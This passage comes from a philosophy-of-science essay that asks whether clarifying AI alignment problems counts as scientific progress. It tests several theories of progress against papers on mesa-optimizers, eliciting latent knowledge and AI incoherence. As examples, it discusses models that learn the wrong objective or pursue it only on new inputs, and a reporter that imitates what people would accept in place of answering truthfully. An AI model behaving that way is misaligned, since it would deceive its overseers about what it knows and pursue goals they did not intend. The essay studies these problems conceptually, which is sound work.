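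*The Hot Mess of AI* differs because it reports experiments. If the measurements are sound, its finding about longer reasoning is new knowledge. Hägele and colleagues had to define error-incoherence before they could state the finding in that form, so on Bird's account the definition promoted progress and the finding constituted it.

The conjectures in the table are what people usually care about. If advanced systems often do learn the wrong objective, then on Bird's account the progress will date from when somebody establishes this, and the 2019 paper will have promoted that progress without being progress itself. Rowbottom could date it from when researchers came to believe the conjecture, with or without good evidence. A funder in 2019 could not have known which of these things would happen, but could have known that the possibility claims were already secure.

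However, these possibility claims are easy to produce, which is a problem for Bird. Suppose someone defines "Tuesday alignment" as doing what people want on Tuesdays, and points out that a system might have it without being aligned on the other six days. This claim is true, justified and probably new, so if any accumulation of knowledge is progress, making the claim is progress too. In *Understanding the Progress of Science*, McCoy points out that all items of knowledge are equally knowledge, so ranking some as more valuable than others requires further considerations. McCoy notes that Bird says this too. One could say that the split between outer and inner alignment is more valuable because it concerns a significant topic, or because it helps explain how training can fail. Both answers seem right, but each appeals to something besides knowledge.

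### Partly false theories

Suppose that trained networks never literally search over plans, but that some of them competently pursue things their training did not reward. A theory of misaligned mesa-optimizers would then be false but partly right, like most theories in the history of science. Bird points out that a false theory T usually entails some weaker proposition T⁻ that is true. Thomson was wrong that a positively charged substrate fills the atom, but his theory entails that atoms contain negatively charged particles, and his experiments gave him reason to believe that. On this view, replacing one false theory with another is progress when scientists come to know more of the true propositions that the theories entail. If a theory that states g is false but approximately right, Bird holds that scientists know the proposition "approximately g".

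Niiniluoto objects that scientists usually state their theories exactly and cannot say at the time how large a margin of error would make them true. He adds that some theories were radically wrong and still had better successors. Astronomers who followed Copernicus, for example, rejected Ptolemy's earth-centred system and did not keep it as "approximately Ptolemy". He also argues that the method may fail to tell progress from regress, since even a worse theory becomes approximately true if the margin is wide enough. Saatsi (2019) argues that a false but justified theory can be progress even if it does not add enough knowledge to account for that progress. According to Niiniluoto, Saatsi also points out that physicists could judge how close Newton's mechanics was to the truth only after they had Einstein's general relativity, so Newton could not have known the approximate version.

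The objection about margins also applies to inner alignment. "Some networks will competently pursue the wrong thing" is only one way to weaken the theory of mesa-optimizers. A safer one is "some networks will behave unexpectedly in new situations". In 2019, nobody could say whether the first claim would turn out to be true. Researchers could have been sure of the second, but it leaves out almost everything distinctive about the theory.

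### Closer to the truth

The truthlikeness account needs no such repair, because it directly allows one false theory to be an improvement on another. But closeness to the truth is hard to define. Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it keeps all the other's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either gains a true consequence or loses a false one. Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed in 1974 that, under this definition, one false theory can never be closer to the truth than another. Suppose the new theory has a true consequence t that the old one lacked. Because the new theory is false, it also has some false consequence f. Then "t and f" is a false consequence of the new theory that the old one lacked, since any theory that implies "t and f" also implies t. So the new theory cannot gain a true consequence without also gaining a false one, and a similar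 argument shows that it cannot lose a false consequence without also losing a true one.

Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie start instead from similarity. Choose a language, and list all the possibilities C₁, C₂ and so on that it can describe in full detail. Exactly one of them, C\*, is the truth. A theory allows some possibilities and excludes the rest, and each possibility lies at some distance between 0 and 1 from C\*. For Oddie, a theory's truthlikeness is 1 minus the average distance from the truth of the possibilities it allows. Niiniluoto uses

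Tr(T, C\*) = 1 − [a · D_min(C\*, T) + b · D_sum(C\*, T)].

D_min is the distance from C\* to the nearest possibility that T allows. D_sum is the sum of the distances from C\* to all the possibilities that T allows, divided by the same sum for every possibility in the language. The weight a is how much we care about getting close to the truth, and b is how much we care about excluding remote errors. Niiniluoto suggests making a twice b.

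Replacing T with T′ is progress if Tr(T, C\*) < Tr(T′, C\*). As nobody knows C\* in advance, scientists have to work with expected truthlikeness on their evidence E:

ExTr(T, E) = Σ Pr(Cᵢ | E) · Tr(T, Cᵢ).

This is the score T would get if Cᵢ were the truth, weighted by how probable the evidence makes Cᵢ. A change of theory seems progressive when it raises this weighted score and is progressive when it raises the actual score, and it can do either without the other.

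Inner alignment provides an example. Suppose a model pursues its training objective on the inputs it saw in training but not on new inputs. Researchers who had never separated the two cases might believe that the model pursues its training objective, which amounts to believing that it does so in both. After reading about inner alignment, they keep their belief about the training inputs and give up their belief about new inputs, without concluding that the latter is false.

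There are four possibilities, and we can measure the distance between any two as the share of the two claims on which they differ. "A and B" allows only one possibility, which matches the truth on one of the two claims, so it scores 0.5 on Oddie's measure. "A" alone allows that possibility and the true one, which score 0.5 and 1. Its average is 0.75, so the researchers have moved closer to the truth by believing less. If B had been true, the same change of mind would have lowered their score from 1 to 0.75.

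With a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, Niiniluoto's measure agrees about the direction of the change but not about its size:

| What the researchers accept | Oddie, B false | Oddie, B true | Niiniluoto, B false | Niiniluoto, B true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| A alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A and not B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 |

The difference matters once the researchers have to judge by the evidence. Suppose they are certain of A and give B a probability of p. On Oddie's measure, "A and B" has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.5p, and "A" alone has 0.75. Dropping B therefore seems progressive only if B is less likely than not, and even then, asserting that B is false would have a higher expected score. Leaving B open is never the best choice on this measure, because its score is always halfway between the scores of the two definite answers. On Niiniluoto's measure, leaving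 B open has the highest expected score of the three options whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

Someone who uses Oddie's measure will therefore tend to undervalue papers that unsettle a belief without replacing it, which is roughly what *Risks from Learned Optimization* did. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which fits the same pattern, A is the claim that a reporter answers honestly about scenes people understand, and B is the claim that it also does so about scenes they don't. The report gives reasons to stop inferring B from A. Niiniluoto's measure rewards this kind of doubt unless the researchers had strong grounds for confidence in B.

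The truthlikeness account also differs from Bird's on what happens when someone learns a new truth. Niiniluoto gives the example of a person who believes that there are 9 or 20 planets, then learns, correctly, that there are 8 or 20, and so concludes that there are 20. Knowledge seems to have accumulated, since the person now knows that the number is 8 or 20, but their theory of the planets has become less truthlike. A researcher could likewise combine a true claim about how training can fail with a false belief about which systems are in danger, and end up further from the truth.

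### When the language changes

All these scores depend on the language used to state the theories. Miller has made this objection for decades, and the four possibilities above are enough to show that it is serious.

Suppose again that A is true and B is false. According to one theory, the model pursues its training objective on neither training inputs nor new ones. According to a second, it pursues the objective only on new inputs. When the theories are described in terms of A and B, the first gets one claim right and scores 0.5, while the second gets both wrong and scores 0.

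We can replace B with C, the claim that the model treats training inputs and new inputs alike, pursuing the objective on both or on neither. The new language can express everything the old one could. The truth is now "A and not C". The first theory becomes "not A, and C", which is wrong on both claims and scores 0. The second becomes "not A, and not C", which is right on one and scores 0.5. Moving from the second theory to the first is therefore progress in the old language but regress in the new one, although neither the theories nor the model has changed.

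The retreat from "A and B" to "A" is less vulnerable to this problem. "A" allows both the truth, which scores 1, and the one possibility that "A and B" allows, which scores less than 1. The average of the two is higher than the score of "A and B", so the step is an improvement on Oddie's measure in any language that distinguishes the same four possibilities. The size of the improvement still depends on the language. In a language whose basic claims are B and C, the score rises from 0 to 0.5, twice the gain in the original language.

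Miller's objection matters for papers that sharpen a problem, because these papers change the language. Suppose a researcher believes a system is aligned, when it is actually outer aligned but not inner aligned. In a language whose only claim about the system is "it is aligned", the belief is false and scores 0. Once the language has separate terms for outer and inner alignment, the same belief becomes "it is outer aligned and inner aligned" and scores 0.5, although nobody has learned anything about the system.

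One could avoid this by fixing a single correct language for all comparisons. Dellsén doubts that science has such a language, and adds that we presumably could not tell which one it was. Niiniluoto proposes a more modest solution, which is to compare only rival answers to the same problem and to translate them into a common framework first. Here that framework has to be the richer one, because the older one cannot express the difference between outer and inner alignment. The old belief then scores 0.5 both before and after the split, so the spurious gain disappears.

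On Niiniluoto's version of the truthlikeness account, splitting a problem into newly named parts is not progress until somebody uses the new terms to change what they believe about AI systems. The terms can still promote progress. Someone who can say only that a system is aligned or that it isn't, for example, cannot state the more cautious view that it pursues its objective in training but may not do so elsewhere. Niiniluoto allows that scientists who had found the most truthlike theory their language could express might still progress by expanding the language and aiming at a deeper truth. He also accepts that choosing which language to expand into requires criteria beyond truthlikeness.

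## Does a sharper statement solve a problem in Larry Laudan's sense?

One such criterion is whether the new terms help researchers solve problems. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan defined scientific progress solely as solving problems. He left truth out because he thought scientists could not use it as a goal. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), he told critics of the book that it is irrational to adopt a goal if nobody knows how to reach it, would recognise having reached it, or can tell whether they are getting closer. But scientists can tell whether a theory solves a problem. A new theory need not solve every problem the old one solved to count as progress, so long as it solves more problems, or more important ones, without creating too many new difficulties.

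### When a theory solves a problem

An empirical problem is a question about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall towards the earth. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, explains that Laudan distinguishes three forms. A problem is solved if some theory has solved it, unsolved if no theory has, and anomalous for a particular theory if a rival has solved it but that theory hasn't. Laudan's anomalies need not conflict with any theory, although "anomaly" more often means an observation that does.

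A theory solves an empirical problem if it and a description of the circumstances together entail that the puzzling thing happens. For example, OpenAI's boat-racing program circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race. One theory is that trained programs do whatever earns the most reward. Given that circling earned more points than finishing, this theory entails that the program would circle, so it solves the problem. A theory can solve a problem without being true, or even well supported. Laudan points out that scientists still credit Ptolemy with explaining why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and Newton with explaining the slightly flattened shape of the earth, although they regard both theories as false.

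Much of what alignment researchers say does not fit this pattern. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could produce a network with the wrong objective. This doesn't entail that any given network has one, so if an agent chased red objects instead of doors, their theory would explain only how that was possible. Laudan conceded that his model covered only deductive explanations and that nobody had developed a statistical version. The alignment problem itself fits even less well, because an answer to "How can developers get a system to pursue the intended goal?" would be a method, not an explanation of something that happens. Questions about why trained systems behave as they do are better candidates for empirical problems.

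### What unsolved problems are worth

According to Moser, Laudan measures a theory's problem-solving effectiveness by

S − A − C.

S is the number of empirical problems the theory solves, weighted by their importance. A is the weighted number of its anomalies. C is the weighted number of its conceptual problems, which are flaws in the theory or conflicts with other accepted views. Replacing one theory with another is progress if the new one scores higher.

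The formula leaves out unsolved problems. This makes sense for comparing theories, because a problem that nobody has solved gives no reason to prefer one theory to another. But once one theory solves it, the problem becomes significant for every rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experimenter sees a trained agent chase red objects, and that explaining this is worth 5 points. While no theory can explain it, every theory gets 0 for it. When one theory does, that theory gains 5 points and each rival that cannot explain it loses 5, so the gap between them grows by 10.

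Philosophers differ in what they say Laudan counts against a theory. Moser mentions only anomalies and conceptual problems, as do Koertge (1981), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, and Shan, in *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress*. Dellsén also includes the problems that a theory leaves unsolved. Naming an unsolved empirical problem leaves the score unchanged on Moser's version and lowers it on Dellsén's, so neither version rewards it.

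### Removing an ambiguity

A theory has an internal conceptual problem if it contradicts itself or is too vague. It has an external one if it clashes with another theory that people have good reason to accept. Theories can clash without contradicting each other. They may be implausible together, or one may be only compatible with the other when it ought to support it. Something like this last kind of clash occurs in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A reporter's perfect score on scenes that people understand ought to support the claim that it will be honest about other scenes, but the human simulator shows that the score is only compatible with that claim.

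Laudan lets clashes with metaphysical, methodological and even ethical or political doctrines count against a scientific theory, and *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"* (1980) criticises him for it. Koertge thought this committed him to saying that critics had been rational to count it against Darwin that his theory contradicted an entrenched ideology. Laudan replied that such doctrines count only to the extent that they are empirically well founded. Vagueness is a less controversial defect, and Koertge herself asks who would deny that clarity matters.

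Laudan held that clarifying or eliminating conceptual problems is central to scientific progress. According to Dellsén, Laudan thought solving an important conceptual problem could be just as progressive as solving an empirical one. On this view, removing an ambiguity can be progress even if nobody explains anything new. Neither Bird's account nor Niiniluoto's counts a definition as progress in this way.

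But conceptual problems do not exist apart from theories, so clarifying a vague phrase counts as progress for Laudan only if some theory relied on that phrase. The definition of "Tuesday alignment", which caused trouble for Bird's account, therefore does not count as progress on Laudan's, because no theory relied on a vague version of the term.

Laudan did not write about alignment, but his definitions can be applied to the three test papers:

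| Paper | Ambiguity removed | Unsolved problem named | Conceptual problem exposed or left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | "Objective" could mean what training rewards or what the system pursues | When do trained networks learn the wrong objective? | Perfect training scores do not show that a network has the right objective |
| *Eliciting latent knowledge* | A "correct" answer could be a true one or one that a person would accept | Which kind of reporter would training produce in real systems? | What it means for a model to "know" something |
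| *The Hot Mess of AI* | "Incoherent" had no exact meaning | Why does variance make up more of the error when models reason for longer? | Error-incoherence does not show whether a system is pursuing a goal |

Only resolving the ambiguities counts as progress for Laudan, and each of them affected a theory. "Incoherent", for example, was a term in Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory. Laudan's account gives nearly the opposite verdict to Bird's on *The Hot Mess of AI*. The definition is progress, but the finding about longer reasoning isn't until a theory explains it. Sohl-Dickstein's theory doesn't explain it, because that theory is about differences between more and less intelligent systems, rather than between longer and shorter reasoning by the same system. Whether the definition is progress also depends on whether the hot mess theory was about error-incoherence. If RobertM is right that the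 measure has little to do with pursuing a goal, the theory may be as vague as before.

### A ledger for outer and inner alignment

Laudan defines a research tradition as a family of theories that share assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. He scores a tradition by how well its latest theories solve problems. The following example uses invented numbers and a simplified tradition.

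Suppose the tradition's central theory is that a trained system's objective is whatever its developers rewarded. The theory explains the boat race and several other failures, which together are worth 12 points, and it has no anomalies. In 2018, members of the tradition already complain that "objective" is vague, because it sometimes means the training score and sometimes the goal behind the system's behaviour. This vagueness subtracts 4 points, so the score is 12 − 4 = 8.

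In 2019, the tradition's members adopt the distinction between outer and inner alignment, and the tradition regains those 4 points. But they can now see that two of their assumptions clash. They have assumed that a system with perfect training scores must have the right objective, but they also accept that training cannot distinguish between two objectives that produce the same behaviour. If this clash takes away 6 points, the score is now 12 − 6 = 6, so the tradition is clearer than before but has 2 fewer points.

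This result is awkward because researchers could protect their tradition's score by never examining its assumptions. One could reply that the clash already existed and the distinction only revealed it. On that view, the 2018 score should have included the clash, making it 12 − 4 − 6 = 2, and the distinction raised the score from 2 to 6.

| | 2018, as scored in 2018 | 2018, as scored in 2019 | 2019 |
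|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical problems solved | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Anomalies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vagueness of "objective" | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Clash about what training can show | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The reply is logically convincing, because two conflicting assumptions conflict whether or not anyone has noticed. But it is not clear that Laudan can use it. He rejected truth as a goal because nobody could recognise it, and nobody can recognise an unnoticed conflict either. If hidden flaws count, today's theories may contain any number of them, and nobody knows how well any theory solves problems. Laudan also credits a theory only with explaining things that people have already observed, so it would be odd for him to count flaws that nobody has noticed.

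He could instead score both versions by what people know when they compare them. In 2019 this means comparing 2 with 6, without guessing at flaws that nobody has found. This method is in the spirit of Laudan's view that scientists should judge rival theories by the best methodology available, even though a better one may replace it. It also separates whether the change was an improvement from whether researchers had been reasonable to accept the old theory, which depends on the arguments available in 2018. Laudan similarly says that sixteenth-century astronomers did not yet have good enough reasons to accept Copernicus's theory, though they could reasonably work on it.

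Some method like this is needed anyway, because otherwise a clarification would get credit only if people had already noticed the confusion. Suppose nobody had noticed that "objective" was vague until the distinction removed the vagueness. If the 2018 score includes only problems people had noticed by 2018, the vagueness didn't count against the old theory, so removing it would get no credit.

Even when both versions are scored in 2019, exposing the clash adds no points. Both versions lose 6 points for the clash, so the whole gain of 4 comes from removing the vagueness. If somebody later resolves the clash, the tradition will gain those 6 points, and exposing the clash will have promoted that progress.

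Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it helps less than it may seem to. According to Moser, Laudan held that it is always rational to pursue a tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals. But a tradition that has just exposed its own flaws will appear to be progressing slowly, or even going backwards, unless researchers reassess its past progress.

### Goat's blood and other false beliefs

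On Laudan's account, a false theory can solve an empirical problem, and the thing it explains need not really happen as long as people believe it does. For example, the fourteenth-century philosopher Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If he had adopted a theory which entailed this, he would have solved an empirical problem in Laudan's sense. As Dellsén reports, Bird objects that this would not be scientific progress, whatever Oresme himself thought.

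Koertge had made a similar objection in 1981. In her example, two inmates of a madhouse work out why one of them is Napoleon, and then why, being Napoleon, he has no white horse. They have solved two problems by the standards of the madhouse. Laudan answered that standards can change without all being equally good. He argued that some methods are better supported than others at any given time, and that scientists have to use the best ones available.

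This handles the case of the inmates, but it handles Oresme's only if the best methods of his time would have led him to doubt the story about goat's blood. If they wouldn't have, Laudan has to call Oresme's theory progress. He may accept that, since he considers it an advantage that his account does not require truth. He thinks we cannot tell whether theories are true, and that we ought to be able to tell whether science is progressing. In *Reevaluando el progreso científico como resolución de problemas*, Islas (2014) also defends the problem-solving approach and calls Bird's arguments against Kuhn and Laudan untenable. Still, it is hard to see what science would have gained from explaining something that never happens. Perhaps Laudan's best answer is that any method worth calling the best available would have required somebody to try the blood on a diamond.

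Alignment research could have its own version of the goat's blood problem. On Laudan's account, a theory that explained why mesa-objectives go wrong would get credit for solving a problem if researchers believed that trained networks had mesa-objectives, even if none did. Hubinger and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by presenting the existence of mesa-optimizers in advanced systems as a conjecture.

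Shan recounts another of Bird's cases, in which scientists replace a false theory with a true one that so far solves fewer problems. In an alignment version, researchers might explain 40 failures of AI systems by supposing that the systems share a hidden goal, then discover that the failures are random variation but work out the details for only 10. If each failure is worth 1 point, the old theory scores 40. The true theory scores 10 − 30 = −20, because the 30 failures that only the old theory explains count as anomalies for the new one. On Laudan's account, replacing the false theory with the true one is therefore a large step backwards. Laudan can say that researchers should pursue the new theory now and accept it once its score overtakes the old one's. This is reasonable advice about what to accept, but it doesn't answer Bird, who thinks that the discovery was already an improvement.

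Moser objects that Laudan's scoring also gives theories credit for makeshift repairs. Suppose again that an agent trained on mazes with red doors chases red objects. Someone could amend the theory that systems pursue what developers reward by adding "except that agents trained on red doors pursue redness". The theory would then entail the agent's behaviour and score higher, although the exception makes it less simple and explains almost nothing else.

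### Declaring a problem unreal

A false belief can create a problem, and giving up the belief can remove the problem. Geologists once had to explain how the earth took its shape within the last 6,000 to 8,000 years. Mellor remarks in *Some Problems about Solving Problems* that this problem presumably vanished when they stopped believing the earth had formed so recently. Laudan himself treated as a pseudo-problem the question, pursued by Popper's followers, of what distinguishes science from everything else. He said that he knew of no aims or methods that all the sciences share and other disciplines lack, and that philosophers should ask which claims are well founded, wherever they come from.

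Dellsén points out that, on Laudan's account, scientists can make progress while keeping the same theories, merely by deciding that an unsolved problem was never a genuine one. This follows only if unsolved problems count against a tradition, as they do in Dellsén's description. Under Moser's formula, dismissing a problem raises the score only if it is an anomaly or a conceptual problem, not if it is one that nobody has solved.

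Suppose alignment researchers assume that every trained network has an objective, and look for the objective of a network that sorts pictures. If the network only applies learned rules of thumb, it has no objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The question of what its objective is would then be a pseudo-problem, and the researchers could stop looking. On Dellsén's version, dropping the question is enough to raise the score. On Moser's, the tradition gains only if it also gives up the theory that every network has an objective, and this removes a conflict with what people know about networks that sort pictures.

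Researchers can also dismiss a problem merely because it is inconvenient. In the ledger, members of the tradition could declare that the clash about training is a pseudo-problem and raise their score from 6 to 12, a bigger gain than they got from the distinction. To justify this, they would need evidence that the problem rests on a mistake, such as evidence that networks have no objectives beyond their behavior. Laudan can demand this evidence because he separates well-founded claims from ill-founded ones, but we cannot tell from the score alone whether researchers had it.

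### Counting and weighing

The ledger used invented weights because Laudan's guidelines help to rank problems but don't include numerical weights. The guidelines, as Moser lists them, make a problem more significant if a rival theory has solved it, if it has been an anomaly for some theory, or if it concerns basic processes that underlie others. A problem also counts for more than a narrower one if any solution to it would also solve the narrower one. An anomaly becomes more serious the further the theory's prediction is from the experimental result and the longer the theory has failed to deal with it.

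Shan objects that problems differ in significance by degrees that nobody knows how to measure, and that anomalies and conceptual problems have no obvious common scale. Sometimes this doesn't matter. In Shan's example, a theory that solves 50 significant problems and has 10 significant difficulties is better than one with 10 solutions and 50 difficulties. But it does matter in the ledger. If the clash had taken off 3 points instead of 6, the score as people recorded it at the time would have risen from 8 to 9 instead of falling from 8 to 6. Scoring both versions in 2019 avoids this difficulty, because the clash then lowers both scores by the same amount, but it doesn't help anyone compare the clarification with an experiment.

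*Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993) reports that between 1840 and 1885 chemists preferred Liebig's theory of acids to Lavoisier's, even though Liebig's had three major conceptual problems and Lavoisier's had one. Lavoisier's theory could not explain why compounds of hydrogen with elements such as chlorine are acids. Laudan could say that the chemists thought this one problem outweighed the other three, or that they thought Liebig's theory explained more. But if he can always choose the weights afterwards to match what scientists did, no historical case could show that his account is mistaken.

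Splitting a problem also makes it unclear how many problems there are. If the alignment problem counts as one problem before the split and two afterwards, a tradition could gain or lose points merely by renaming things. Laudan admitted in 1981 that his account still needed clear criteria for telling problems apart and for weighing them. Thomas Nickles, in *What is a Problem that We Might Solve It?* (1981), criticised Laudan's theory of problems and proposed another. One sensible rule would be that the parts of a problem cannot together be worth more than the whole. Splitting the alignment problem would then earn no credit, and solving inner alignment would earn part of the credit for solving the whole problem.

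Partial solutions are difficult to score too. For Laudan, a theory either entails the thing to be explained or it doesn't, and Koertge objects that Laudan doesn't distinguish a solution from a good solution. Laudan replied that he has to know which problems a theory solves before he can judge the theory, so whether it solves a problem can't depend on how good the theory is. Mellor prefers to judge the quality of a solution separately from the importance of the problem, since how well Newton's theory explains falling bodies has little to do with how much anyone wants to know. This separation is useful in alignment, where a complete explanation of a trivial failure and a rough explanation of a dangerous one both have some value, but for different reasons.

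### Progress that a community misses

Laudan thinks a scientific community can tell whether it is making progress by examining the problems its theories solve. Shan objects that communities sometimes fail to notice their own progress. Gregor Mendel's 1865 paper on peas provided a promising way to solve a long-standing problem about the mechanism of heredity, but its significance went largely unrecognised until 1900. If a community can recognise progress, it is strange that the people studying heredity overlooked such an important example for so long.

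Laudan could answer that they would have recognised the progress if they had examined Mendel's work properly. This may be true of those who never read it, but the biologist W. F. R. Weldon read it after its rediscovery and still resisted Mendel's approach, partly because he could not reproduce Mendel's way of distinguishing dominant from recessive characters.

Niiniluoto's distinction between real and estimated progress would account for Mendel's case, because his work was real progress and the community's estimate of it was wrong. But Laudan holds that a goal is rational only if scientists can effectively recognise when they reach or approach it. Niiniluoto thinks this is too strict, and that a goal can be rational if there are reasonable indicators of progress towards it. If Laudan relaxed the requirement to allow for Mendel, he would lose much of his case against truth as a goal.

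A clarification can also go unnoticed. Suppose that in 2012 someone had separated the two meanings of "objective" in a blog post that nobody read. Everyone else's theories would have remained vague, so on Laudan's account the tradition would not have progressed until other researchers adopted the distinction. That seems right about the tradition, although the blogger had already done the intellectual work. On Shan's own account, defining problems is part of progress, and progress can occur before the community recognises it.

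## Can defining a problem well be progress in itself?

Shan thinks that Kuhn and Laudan took problems too much for granted. Kuhn treats a puzzle as whatever a scientific community has decided to solve, and Laudan says little about how researchers arrive at their unsolved problems. But scientists often regard a new question as an achievement. In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin asked how the struggle for existence would affect variation, and whether selection, which breeders used so effectively, could also operate in nature. According to Shan, nobody had formulated these questions before, and they went on to guide the study of evolution.

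On this view, defining a problem involves proposing, refining, and specifying it. Proposing a problem means stating it in some initial form, such as asking how to get AI systems to do what people want. Refining it means improving that form, for example by separating outer from inner alignment. Specifying it means turning it into narrower questions that somebody can work on, such as how to train an honest reporter. Sharpening a problem statement means refining or specifying it.

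In 2019, Shan wrote that science progresses if scientists propose more useful research problems and their corresponding solutions. On this definition, adding problems is progress only if the new ones are more useful than the old ones. *The Functional Approach* (Shan 2022) revised the definition to say that science progresses if and only if scientists propose more useful "exemplary practices". An exemplary practice is a particular way of defining and solving problems, including its concepts, hypotheses, experiments and reasoning. It is useful if other people can repeat it and it gives them a reliable framework for solving problems and finding new ones across different fields. Shan identifies four virtues in this account of usefulness: repeatability, problem-defining novelty, problem-solving promise and interdisciplinarity.

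### From Darwin's questions to Mendel's

The main example is the early study of heredity. In 1868, Darwin set out five problems:

- How can a remote ancestor's trait suddenly reappear?
- How can the effects of using a limb more, or less, pass to a child?
- How can the male sexual element sometimes affect the mother as well as the egg?
- How does an animal regrow a limb from exactly where it lost it?
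- What connects the various modes of reproduction?

Darwin proposed that cells throw off particles called gemmules, which circulate through the body, pass to the offspring and sometimes lie dormant for generations. Dormant gemmules would explain why old traits reappear. But nobody had a reliable way to test the theory by experiment.

Mendel asked the narrower questions of how many different forms appear among the descendants of hybrid peas, and in what proportions. For a single pair of traits, he found that half of the hybrids' seeds grow into hybrids again, a quarter breed true for the dominant trait, and a quarter breed true for the recessive trait. Out of 400 seeds, a gardener should expect about 200 hybrids and 100 of each pure form, and can check this by growing them. Carl Correns repeated the work successfully and Hugo de Vries applied it to other plants. They and William Bateson then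 asked whether the same principles hold for every species.

Shan concludes that the move from Darwin's approach to Mendel's was progress because Mendel's way of defining and solving problems was more useful. This is plausible, but Mendel's paper came three years before Darwin's book, so Mendel had already proposed more useful problems when Darwin proposed his. Yet Shan counts Darwin's work as progress too. The two judgments are consistent only if we compare a proposal with what a community is already using. A clarification could then be progress for researchers who have nothing better, but not for those who do.

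Some of Darwin's questions also rested on false beliefs. He asked how a father leaves hereditary traces in the mother that show up in her later offspring, but biologists no longer think this happens. His question is rather like asking why goat's blood splits diamonds, the example that raised a problem for Laudan's account. Shan says that including problem-defining in the account answers Bird's objection about false theories, but a false theory can lead to new questions as easily as to solutions. The requirement of a reliable framework is a better defence, since questions about things that never happen are unlikely to provide such a framework.

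The philosopher Nicholas Rescher studied how questions change as knowledge grows. Most questions presuppose something, so as scientists learn more, they can ask questions that nobody could have asked before, and they drop others. For example, nobody could ask about a network's mesa-objective before researchers had the concept of a mesa-optimizer.

This suggests a rival explanation, that better questions look like progress because they show researchers already know more. "When does training produce the wrong objective?" becomes a pressing question once people see that a perfect training score doesn't determine which objective a model has learned. Bird could say that this realization was the progress and the question merely followed from it.

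### A problem with no solution attached

Mendel published his questions together with experiments, concepts and laws, so the genetics case does not show what his questions would have been worth alone. Both definitions of progress join problems to solutions, but the 2019 definition uses "if" and the 2022 definition uses "if and only if". Read literally, only the 2019 definition allows for another kind of progress that consists of a question alone. This difference is probably unintended, since Shan already denied in 2019 that new knowledge counts as progress when it does not make defining and solving problems more useful.

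Bird objected that not all progress involves solving a problem, and Mizrahi objected that solved problems are still central to Shan's account. Shan replied that defining and solving problems are too intertwined to assess separately. This answers the charge that the account focuses only on solving, but it also means that stating a problem is not progress by itself. Shan also says that it would be surprising if new research problems were not among the constituents of scientific progress. The two remarks are compatible if a new problem counts as progress only together with the rest of a useful practice.

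However, progress need not include a successful solution. Shan says a solution usually has a vocabulary, practical guides to procedure, hypotheses and patterns of reasoning. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) has all four. Its vocabulary includes "direct translator" and "human simulator", and its procedure is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder's strategies are the hypotheses, and the pattern of reasoning is to look for a single possible case in which a strategy fails. Christiano and colleagues therefore offered a way of working on the problem, although none of their strategies solved it.

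So ELK can count as progress under the 2022 definition if it is useful as a practice. It fits the 2019 definition less well, because that definition requires problems with "corresponding solutions", and a strategy that the breaker has defeated hardly counts as a solution. Shan also required more *testable* problems in 2019, but changed "testable" to "novel" in the later definition. An argument can test whether a strategy works in every possible case, whereas an experiment can only find failures.

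The assessments below apply the four virtues to the three test papers. Shan's own example is genetics, so these assessments are this report's and not Shan's.

| Virtue | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | *Eliciting latent knowledge* | *The Hot Mess of AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Others can use the split, but it comes with no procedure for finding a network's objective | Others have played the game and added strategies and counterexamples | Anyone who can run a model many times on questions with known answers can compute error-incoherence |
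| Problem-defining novelty | When does training produce the wrong objective? | How can training favour an honest reporter over one that imitates people? | Why does variance make up more of the error when models reason for longer? |
| Problem-solving promise | No reliable method | No strategy that survives the worst case | A way to check whether a remedy makes errors less scattered |
| Interdisciplinarity | Mostly within AI | Raises a philosophical question about what it means for a model to know something | Borrows its measure from statistics |

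ELK does best on repeatability. *ELK prize results* shows that people outside the original team could carry on the game, much as Correns carried on Mendel's work. Players may disagree about who has won a round, because the game relies on human judgment about what a model "knows". Weldon had similar trouble with Mendel's categories.

ELK's novelty is more doubtful, since Christiano and colleagues said that others had stated versions of the problem before. Their new contribution was mostly the narrower questions that arise from the game, such as how to stop a penalty on complicated reporters from favouring the human simulator. ELK is weaker still on interdisciplinarity. Mendel's approach generated problems that specialists in cells, evolution and breeding could investigate, whereas ELK raises a question for philosophers without giving them a reliable way to work on it.

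Problem-solving promise is the hardest virtue to judge. Mendel's approach had already worked on peas when others took it up, whereas nobody has a worst-case solution to ELK, and there may not be one. But promise is about what a framework will help people do, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* already draws on ELK to introduce a training method. If that method or a similar one works well, ELK will look much more like Mendel's paper.

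Whether ELK counts as progress therefore depends on how one compares repeatability and promise. Its way of working is more repeatable than that of earlier statements of the problem, but perhaps no more promising. Shan says that a qualitative notion of usefulness avoids Laudan's difficulty with weights. That is true when one practice is better than another in every respect, as Mendel's arguably was. But if one practice is more repeatable and the other more promising, one still has to decide which matters more.

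### What a community knows

In *How Intellectual Communities Progress*, Ross (2020) treats questions separately from solutions. He first asks whose knowledge matters. Chemistry does not regress when one chemist forgets the boiling point of mercury, or progress when a colleague reminds her. Ross concludes that progress depends on what a community knows as a group, not simply on how many of its members know it. For example, a police department can know who committed a crime when only the detectives on the case do, because the department assigned them to find out.

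A group does not know something just because some of its members do. In one of Ross's examples, three logicians prove new theorems, tell nobody, and die in a balloon accident that also destroys the laptops holding their proofs. Their field made no progress, even though the three of them knew something new.

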